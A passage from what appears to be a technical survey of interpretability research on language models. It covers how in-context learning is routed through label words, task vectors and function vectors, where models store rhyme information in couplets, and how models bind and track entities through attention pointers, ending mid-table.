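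GPT-2 XL is also a weak basis for a theory of in-context learning. It scored 15.4% on the emotion task, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four labels. However, Wang and colleagues repeated the isolation and attention tests on film reviews with LLaMA-33B, using the labels "A" and "B". The model reached 83% accuracy and showed the same pattern, which is reassuring because these labels have no inherent connection to whether a review is positive or negative.

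### Separating the review from the label

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) later used probes to show that the token just before a label passes its encoding of the text to the label's hidden state. This happened to almost the same extent when the label was wrong.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested whether models use that information. They gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and measured the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one, which they call the margin. At a margin of 2, the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

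They first exchanged the two labels throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. Patching only the value vectors at the label positions, in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B, reproduced 86% of the effect. They then kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 2.87, and patching only the keys at the label positions in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of the drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

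So the hidden state at "foo" holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. Heads at the last position use the class to select where to attend, then copy the label at that position. An attention map shows heavy weight on "foo" but doesn't show that the sentence before it determined that weight.

These results support the label-word account but place the gathering step in deeper layers. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 move class information to the label. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching the label positions in layers 0 to 6 had almost no effect. This is another reason to suspect that isolating labels in the first five layers mostly disrupts the format, although the two studies use different models and labels.

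Gao and Gao also tried meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped them so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". In Qwen3-4B, the average margin was 5.40 with the normal labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum, 2.87, is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that follows what the words mean. The label itself therefore matters here, and its meaning accounts for about half of the normal margin. This part mostly bypasses the heads that look up the examples, so attention to the labels doesn't measure it.

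For the film reviews, a deletion score on "positive" could combine three effects, because deleting the word removes an answer to copy, the stored class of the review and a reminder that "positive" is an option. Replacing "A warm, funny film" with a hostile review but keeping its label would help to separate these effects. Gao and Gao's results cover only short sentences, two labels and up to twelve examples, in models of at most 8 billion parameters.

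### Format words and links between examples

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, objected that the label-word account leaves out the template (words like "Article:" and "Answer:", with their colons and line breaks). They ran the whole prompt and then restricted which positions the new text could attend to. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on six tasks fell from 70.7% by 3.8 points when they hid the content words of the examples and by 32.8 points when they hid the template.

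Bai and colleagues also tested deleting the content words from the prompt instead of hiding them. Llama 7B's accuracy was 54.9% with the words deleted and 72.8% with them only hidden, so other positions must have picked up some of their content. But they kept the labels visible in every condition, so the content could have been in the labels rather than the template. Hiding the template also lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 85.0% to 0.9% on a news task with four topics. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering with topic names.

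Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested separators more directly in Gemma-2 2B, on tasks such as turning a country into its capital. They replaced the keys and values that one position could read from another with those from a prompt of random words that had the same separators. Doing this for every connection involving a separator, except the last separator in the prompt, did little harm to performance on any of the five tasks. The earlier separators may mark the prompt as a list of pairs, but they don't have to carry the content of the pairs.

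Bakalova and colleagues tested the simplest version of the label-word account by keeping only the connections from each input to its own output, from those outputs to the last separator, and from the new input to that separator. This preserved at least 85% of normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, naming capitals and capitalising words. Adding connections between examples brought all five tasks to at least 90%. In a list of capitals, the hidden state at "Paris" therefore reflects earlier pairs as well as "France", and part of the attribution score on one example's output may belong to another example.

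Separators became more important when the examples were ambiguous. In a task that turns verbs into the past tense, "put → put" could also be an example of copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model was right 95% of the time, the model without the earlier separators 85%, and the simplest route 56%. The hidden states at the clear examples depended on the ambiguous examples around them. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced these states with states from a prompt in which every example was clear, accuracy dropped sharply.

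Findings also differ on whether similarity to the new input affects what the last position reads. Gao and Gao found that the last position favours labels whose sentences match the new one. In the Gemma experiments, swapping in keys or queries from other valid prompts for the same task hardly changed accuracy, so similarity mattered little. The results probably differ because a classifier has to choose between labels, whereas every country in a list illustrates the same rule.

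### Task vectors at the final arrow

If the last position collects a rule from all the examples, its hidden state should let the model apply that rule without them. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested this with prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow".

They replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", so that the state at the final arrow couldn't depend on the real question. They saved that state after an intermediate layer and called it the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this patch kept about 80% to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without it, the models reached 10% to 20%.

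The vector can also override examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. With past-tense examples and the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

The arrow is thus a carrier position for the rule. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the examples. If so, a high attribution score at the arrow combines contributions from many source tokens, so it can't show which example mattered.

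### Function vectors from a few attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that bring the rule to the last position. They averaged each head's output there over many valid prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Then they put this average into prompts $\tilde p$ whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

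$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

They kept the set $\mathcal A$ of heads with the largest average gain across tasks, ten of them in GPT-J, and summed their average outputs into a function vector:

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

These heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, as the label-word account would predict.

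A function vector is added to the hidden state, whereas a task vector replaces it. With no examples in the prompt, adding a function vector at the last position, about a third of the way up the model, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so these figures don't measure accuracy on all questions. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

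### Replications in other models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested task and function vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, and compared the model's accuracy with each vector to its accuracy with five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

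| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The best layer and number of heads varied widely between models and tasks. For capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, the function vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, which is half the heads in the model. Training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no feature that explained the differences.

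A transfer can fail even if the arrow holds the rule. The model may have spread the rule over more heads or layers than the patch covers, or it may need the examples for something else, such as the format. But the results show that we can't assume the final separator completely summarises the examples in every model.

Even when a function vector transfers successfully, it may select an ability the model already has and contain little of what the examples taught. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which covers 12 tasks and six models, function vectors worked best on tasks the models could already do without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). Transfer can also fail, as it did for sentiment in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), where function vectors pushed models away from the desired tone.

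*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right function vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, its effect was 0.54, while three vectors that should have been irrelevant had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. The researchers also kept the task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse. In these models, the vector seems to work at least partly by pushing the output towards particular words.

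## Rhyming couplets: when the rhyme moves to the line break

To finish a rhyming couplet, a language model has to carry the sound of the first line's last word to the end of the second line. Most models that researchers have tested keep reading the sound from that word, but a few copy the sound to the line break and read it from there.

Researchers at Anthropic reported the first case in 2025, in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to break the model's internal activity into features, most of which respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there,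 the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the features influenced the middle of the line as well as its end.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how the team tested the location. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the team did not analyse the hidden states at the last word of the first line. The line break may therefore not be the only position that holds the rhyme.

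### Predicting the rhyme with a probe

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. Each probe had to predict, from a single hidden state, the rhyme word the model would later write. If the first line ended in "fright" and the model later wrote "night", the correct prediction was "night".

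Control probes trained on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and a probe at the line break did far better at predicting it. This doesn't mean that the model had already chosen the word, because detecting a sound such as "-ight" narrows the options to a few common words.

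A more useful comparison is between the line break and the first word of the second line. If information about the rhyme just spread forward through the text, probes should do about equally well at both. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break was clearly better. The gap in accuracy grew with model size, from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

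Ma and Rui warn that the probes may have found rhyme information that no later computation uses. The line break comes right after the rhyme word and may attend to it strongly, so its hidden state could pick up the word's sound anyway.

### Replacing "fright" with "fear"

They used activation patching to find out whether the models use it. One of their clean prompts reads:

> A rhyming couplet:
>
> She felt a sudden sense of fright,
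>
> and hoped that

The corrupted prompt is the same except that "fear" replaces "fright". Ma and Rui patched one hidden state at a time from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, let the model finish the line, and counted how often the ending rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 endings per pair for each layer and position.

| First line ends in | Corrupted version | Second line begins | Example ending after a patch |
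|---|---|---|---|
| doom | dread | when suddenly they | heard a creaking bed |
| bliss | joy | until they all | became a toy |
| dark | night | and then she | saw a strange and eerie light |
| grief | pain | as though the | sky had lost its rain |
| fright | fear | and hoped that | someone would appear |

The two words in each pair are close in meaning, so swapping them changes the line's sound much more than its meaning. The endings in the table all come from patches at the last word of the first line, in layers 0 to 10. "Someone would appear" came from a patch at layer 1, where the state probably still contains little more than the word "fear". These examples show what a successful patch looks like, but they aren't evidence that the rhyme has moved.

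In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word worked well in the early layers, then lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of endings took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). By then the line break already carries the sound, so changing the last word's state has little effect. The same thing happens in factual recall, where changing the state at a country's name has little effect once the last position holds the answer. The interval is wide because the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

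Ma and Rui also patched all layers of one position at once. The table gives the percentage of endings that took the new rhyme in nine of the models.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
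| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui conclude that every model except Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme word throughout. That is convincing for the larger models, but not for Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-1.7B. Patching the last word also had no effect in Qwen3-0.6B, and it worked only 15% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B. These two models may be too poor at rhyming for the test to work.

In two controls on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the last word with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Almost no endings took the new rhyme, so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. They also repeated the main experiment with steering, which adds the average difference between lines with two different rhymes to a hidden state. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 worked for 85% to 95% of endings. It did not work at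 the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

The comma before the line break did not carry the rhyme. Gemma's tokenizer gives the comma its own position, and patching that position had almost no effect, although commas in other models store the sentiment of a clause. Tokenization alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Qwen and Llama, which don't use it in the same way, merge it with the comma into a single token, but the smaller Gemma-3 models share the 27B model's tokenizer and don't use the line break either.

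### The five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the sound to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. So they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention the line break gives to the last word, and replaced the outputs of several top-ranked heads together.

Three heads gave the last word nearly all of their attention, with weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, but replacing their outputs at the line break with those from the corrupted run did almost nothing. Also replacing the outputs of the next two heads, which come from a group with much lower weights of about 0.35 to 0.55, made 46% of endings take the new rhyme.

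The paper doesn't establish why the top three heads are not enough. They may mostly copy something other than the sound, such as the meaning of the word. Alternatively, all five may copy part of the sound, and the line break may still favour "fright" until enough of them supply "fear". No head was enough on its own, which fits the second explanation better, but testing the fourth and fifth heads without the other three would help settle it. Either way, the ranking gave Ma and Rui a short list of heads to test but didn't show how much each one mattered.

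The outputs in this test came from a complete run on the corrupted prompt, so they could include changes that reached the heads from elsewhere. Ma and Rui therefore used a two-stage version of path patching:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced by the one from the "fear" prompt, and saved what each head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again and replaced only the outputs of the chosen heads at the line break with the saved ones.

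With the same five heads, 57% of endings took the new rhyme, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer (57/63). The remaining 10% could easily be noise, since the interval for the 90% figure extends above 100%. The difference between 57% and the 46% from the simpler test could easily be noise too. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 the rate fell to 32%.

In this test, neither randomly chosen heads nor a control set of heads chosen for their attention to the comma had any effect. Replacing feed-forward outputs at the line break also had no effect. So in this model, a small number of attention heads move the rhyme to the line break.

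### Whether the model normally reads the line break

Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses the state at the line break to rhyme when it writes normally, or whether that state influences the rhyme only when a researcher replaces it. An experiment by Maar and colleagues partly answers this. They stopped Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. It rhymed badly when they blocked both, but still rhymed well when they blocked only one. With the last word blocked, the rhyme presumably reached the second line through the line break, where no one had altered the state. The model can therefore use what it normally stores at the line break.

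But the model can also get the sound from the last word, so it doesn't need the line break to rhyme. Still, Ma and Rui's late patches suggest that the line break is the main source in an undisturbed run, since changing the last word after around layer 33 makes little difference.

Maar and colleagues also steered 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, one position at a time. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all of them. At the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2 9B. Size doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma-2 9B does and the larger Gemma-3-12B and 70-billion-parameter Llama don't. No one has identified the difference in architecture or training that accounts for this.

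In Gemma-2 9B, two heads in layers 30 and 31 read much of the rhyme information. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break in four couplets and recorded these heads' outputs. Inserting those outputs into a run without steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. They also found a feature in this model that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the sound is no longer needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break.

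### What counts as planning

Ma and Rui's patches show only that the line break holds a sound, although their title, *Where's the Plan?*, suggests that it holds a plan. A model could copy "-ear" from "fear" to the line break and choose "appear" only just before writing it. Other researchers require more than this before they call it planning.

Maar and colleagues also require the words in the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme. To test this, they deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the line leads up to the rhyme, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with something like "trick" more often than chance. All the models passed the test. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to theirs.

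Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a similar condition but reached a more negative result. They define a model as planning if it represents a future word or idea, and this representation causes it to write both that word or idea and a context that suits it. For example, a model that represents "accountant" before writing it can choose "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did this fairly reliably.

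In couplets, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the same model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But steering didn't make the earlier words of the second line fit the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each case.

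The two tests may disagree because they measure different things. A short phrase such as "in the" can make "night" likely even if the model prepared for it only two words earlier. The line would then pass Maar and colleagues' test. Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of such short-range preparation in the larger Qwen models.

They also found how Qwen3 gets the rhyme. Late in the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound. With these features suppressed, every model except the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets it had previously rhymed correctly. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 continues to rely on the rhyme word, since a model that can look up the sound when it needs it doesn't have to store a copy at the line break.

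*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in terms of single words. A feature counts as planning if it points to a specific future word, and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token leading up to the future word, and removes that word. When the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so the researchers classified the line as improvised.

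| Study | What the early state must control | What must happen to the words in between |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | The rhyme sound | No condition |
| Maar and colleagues | The rhyme sound | They must make the rhyme more likely |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A word or idea | They must suit it |
| Nainani and colleagues | A specific word | They must change when the feature is suppressed |

A model that stores only a sound at the line break could meet Ma and Rui's condition for planning but not the one set by Nainani and colleagues. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model plans and still agree about where it stores the rhyme.

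### A line break that captures only the next word

Jacopin repeated the search in small models, and the results show how an intervention at the line break can mislead. With a transcoder for Gemma-2 2B, Jacopin suppressed features for one rhyme and added a feature for "around" at the line break before the last line of a poem. The added feature pushed the model towards saying "around" immediately, and the word began the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The feature had no clear effect on the rhyme. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, which could be mistaken for weak evidence of a plan, but some of those lines ended in "around" itself. Without them, the numbers were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could explain.

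Jacopin then patched the line break without using any features, in pairs of poems whose text up to the line break differed only in the last word. Replacing one poem's state at the line break with the other's in every layer produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The two states were measurably different, so the line break encoded something about the previous word. But this model rhymed only 20% to 42% of the time on such poems, and the patching test covered no other model.

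### The same probe result with and without an effect

A tool that coloured each position in "She felt a sudden sense of fright," by how well a probe there predicts the coming rhyme would highlight both "fright" and the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B. But the line break is a carrier position only in Gemma. In the other two models, researchers can replace the line break's state in every layer with almost no effect on the rhyme.

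The probe results differed among the three families. Every Gemma-3 model had a clear gap, but patching the line break in the 12-billion-parameter version changed none of the 100 endings, so a clear gap does not establish use. Gemma-3-27B had a larger gap than the smaller Gemma models, and a large enough gap might indicate use. If there is such a threshold, researchers could find it only by intervening on the models.

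Hanna and Ameisen found the same mismatch outside poetry. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. In Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the state at that token in all layers with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The animal may have been predictable from the rest of the prompt, which the patch left unchanged.

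Token attribution wouldn't reveal the difference between the three large models either, because replacing "fright" with "fear" changes the rhyme in all of them. An attention map would show strong attention to the rhyme at most positions in the second line, even though it has little effect on the next word there. The two heads that Maar and colleagues studied in Gemma-2 9B attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they contribute significantly to the next word at only a few positions, usually near the end.

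## Tracking entities: tokens that direct attention without holding the answer

Given the prompt "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?", a language model answers by copying "Einstein". The answer also depends on other words, such as "friend". These words can affect the answer by changing how much attention the last position gives to "Einstein", even if their own hidden states don't contain the name. Their influence is therefore not enough to show that their hidden states have picked up the name, the way a comma's can pick up the sentiment of a clause.

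The attention formula allows for both. If a word in the prompt changes slightly, the output of a head at position $t$ changes by about

$$\Delta o_t \approx \sum_i \Delta\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i + \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,\Delta v_i$$

The first sum is the effect of changed attention weights, and the second is the effect of changed contents. A token attribution based on deletion or gradients combines the two in one score. A method that holds attention weights fixed measures only the second.

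### Removing a weight after the softmax

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. It puts 100 famous names into five prompts, one of which presents "Einstein is my friend" as a fact, then asks for only the friend's name. It calls the tokens around the name "context tokens".

Ordinary attention knockout acts before the softmax, so it increases the remaining weights. In a method they call attention lobotomy, He and colleagues instead let the softmax compute all the weights and then set the selected ones to zero. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference for a position that attends to three words.

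| | "Einstein" | "friend" | "fact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weights | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Knockout of "Einstein" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lobotomy of "Einstein" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

After the knockout, the position draws 2.5 times as much from "friend" and "fact" as before, which alone could cause a wrong answer. Lobotomy avoids this side effect. It removes the same term as Value Zeroing, but only for the reading positions the researcher selects.

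Lobotomy also has a drawback, because the weights now sum to 0.4, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1. It can also change a model's final output more than masking does. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two interventions on the first token in a robot-control model. Masking the token before the softmax disturbed the attention output more, on average, than removing only its value, but it changed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states.

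### Blocking the other words from the name

He and colleagues first stopped all context tokens from attending to the name, but let the last position attend to everything, including the name. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". They conclude that context tokens help the model copy the exact name. But they also counted "J. R. R. Tolkien" as inexact when the prompt said "Tolkien", so some of these answers are hardly failures.

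In two of the five prompts, many answers were wrong. One asks which item among "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" is a person's name, and the model answered "Mouse". In both prompts, the last position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in late layers, while in the other three it had barely changed. When He and colleagues reset this attention to its normal values, almost all the answers were correct again. The context tokens had therefore been helping the last position attend to the name.

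Word order may explain why only two prompts failed so badly. In both, the description comes after the name, as in "Einstein is my friend". The causal mask prevents the state at "Einstein" from recording that he is the friend, so a later position has to make the connection. In the other three prompts, the description comes first, as in "the person's name is Einstein", so the state at the name can already mark it as the one to copy.

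When He and colleagues restored the context tokens' attention to the name in only two neighbouring layers, exact copying improved substantially in both failing prompts. Layers 5 and 6 worked best of the three pairs they tried.

They then ran the opposite test, in which context tokens could attend to the name but the last position couldn't. Almost all the answers were wrong names or not names at all. If "friend" had held a usable copy of "Einstein", the last position could have read it there. So the context positions generally aren't carrier positions for the name, although the model depends on them to find it.

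A deletion score could be high for "friend" in this prompt because the answer depends on the word, but that wouldn't show that the position of "friend" contains "Einstein". A score computed with frozen attention weights could be close to zero for "friend" and understate its importance, because it leaves out the word's effect on where the model attends.

He and colleagues also tested where the copying happens by giving the model access to the name in only 8, 10 or 12 neighbouring layers at a time. The model never produced the right person when it had access only in its first half, but often did with access in the second half, especially around layer 20 and near the end. In the other layers, a random control token replaced the name. Letting those layers attend to this token generally improved copying, even though its content was wrong. Early attention to a position can therefore help later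 layers use that position, even when those early layers see a random token there.

### "A physicist" as a possible exception

He and colleagues looked for context tokens that do hold the name. They again blocked the last position from attending to the name, but added a short description after it, such as "a physicist" for Einstein or "a writer" for Shakespeare. Most answers were still wrong, but substantially more were right than without the description. Descriptions of someone else didn't help, and "a human", which is true of everyone on the list, helped very little. They conclude that a description can store a name if it is correct and closely associated with the person.

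They argue that the model can't be guessing, because "a physicist" fits Newton as well as Einstein. But Einstein is an obvious guess for a famous physicist, as Shakespeare is for a writer. Guessing would also fail after a wrong description or after "a human", so it would produce the same pattern of results. Replacing "Einstein" with a placeholder before "a physicist" would show how many of the right answers come from guessing. Without that test, a high attribution score on "physicist" could mean that the position holds a copy of the name or that the word helps the model guess it.

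### Addresses for values that come later

In these experiments, the name was already in the prompt, but often a model has to find something that the prompt attaches to a name. A prompt might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. The causal mask keeps "Thailand" out of the state at the first "Bob", because the country comes later. But Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that this state can contain an address that a later state associates with the country. So even if a probe doesn't find "Thailand" at the first "Bob", that position may still help the model retrieve it.

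The evidence for such addresses comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They proposed that a model adds a marker, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. For name $e$ and country $a$ in pair number $k$, the states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ represents the word and $b$ the marker. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker matches Bob's.

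Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over many prompts. They then swapped the markers in LLaMA-30B without changing the parts of the states that represent the words themselves. They included the token right after each name in the swap, because it also carries the name's marker.

| Markers exchanged between | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
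|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| The two names | 0% | 1% |
| Both names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between two cities would give 50%, so an accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of markers restored the matches and the right answers. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model matches markers, at least on this task. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task on which models use a different method.

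Changing the state at "Alice" can therefore change the answer from "Paris" to "Bangkok" even though that state contains neither France nor Thailand. A high attribution score at "Alice" may reflect only the address that directs attention to the answer.

It is also hard to tell from a wrong answer whether the model lost the value or the address. Ravulapalli and Chadha write the probability of a right answer as

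$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a$$

where $b$ is the chance of guessing correctly, $s$ the probability that the model retains the value, and $a$ the probability that it can then access it. Retaining half the values and finding all of them gives the same $p$ as retaining all of them and finding half. In eight models that had to remember eight pairs, adding 256 tokens of filler lowered median accuracy from 54% to 20%, but accuracy alone can't show which of the two failed.

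### Three kinds of pointer

The last position can use an address only if it has a second copy of the marker to match against it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) calls this copy a pointer. When the pointer matches an address, the attention head copies the information stored alongside that address, which the paper calls the payload.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that the pointer can take several forms. In one illustration, the prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. The researchers replace the state at the last position with one from another prompt, in which the second pair is "Ann loves pie" and the question is about Ann. There are three possible results:

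- "jam", if the state points to the second pair (a positional pointer)
- "ale", if it points to whatever goes with Ann (a lexical pointer)
- "pie", if it points directly to that word (a reflexive pointer)

They found a mixture of all three in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied on position for groups near the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, the positional pointer alone accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the other two mattered more. Training can also change the mixture. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues found that training on images made models rely less on position.

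A model needs reflexive pointers because the causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. "Pie" comes after "Ann", so the "Ann" position can't hold a copy of "pie" for the model to find when it answers "Who loves pie?" The model must first retrieve a pointer to "Ann" itself.

The name in a question can therefore matter for different reasons. In "What does Ann love?", the model might use "Ann" to find whatever is paired with that name, or only to identify the second pair as the one it needs. An attribution score for "Ann" would look the same in both cases.

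### A rabbit, a sock and a swap

Pointers become more complicated when the prompt changes who has what. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts about three boxes. In one example, the first three sentences put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The next sentence is an instruction to swap the contents of Boxes S and R. The last part is a question about what is in Box R, followed by "Answer:".

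The right answer is "sock". A model could work out the new contents of every box as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it reaches a question about a box.

Oh and Demberg patched hidden states in Gemma-2-9B to see which account fits. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" in the second sentence to the final colon, without passing through a later mention of a box. Information about the two boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap sentence onwards. If the model had stored a complete new state after the swap, information about the sock should have travelled with the updated Box R.

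They also found that patching the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, confined to the box in question, while patching the final colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. Patching the colon would probably have the stronger effect under either account because the answer forms there, so the direct route from "sock" is better evidence.

They then looked for the attention heads that select the object. They used a second prompt whose answer was the first object in the list. They copied only the attention weights of one group of heads at the colon from that prompt into the original, where the first object is the rabbit. This raised the model's score for "rabbit" by 6.79, which multiplies its probability relative to any word with an unchanged score by almost 900. In a control that changed the objects but not their addresses, copying the weights raised the score of the new object,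 "egg", by only 0.26. These heads therefore direct the model to a place in the list and don't carry the object.

In a final test, Oh and Demberg changed the markers in the queries and keys of these heads. The table shows how much attention shifted from the correct pair towards another, and how far the logit difference moved towards the other pair's object.

| Marker changed in | Ratio of attention (other pair to right pair) multiplied by | Change in logit difference |
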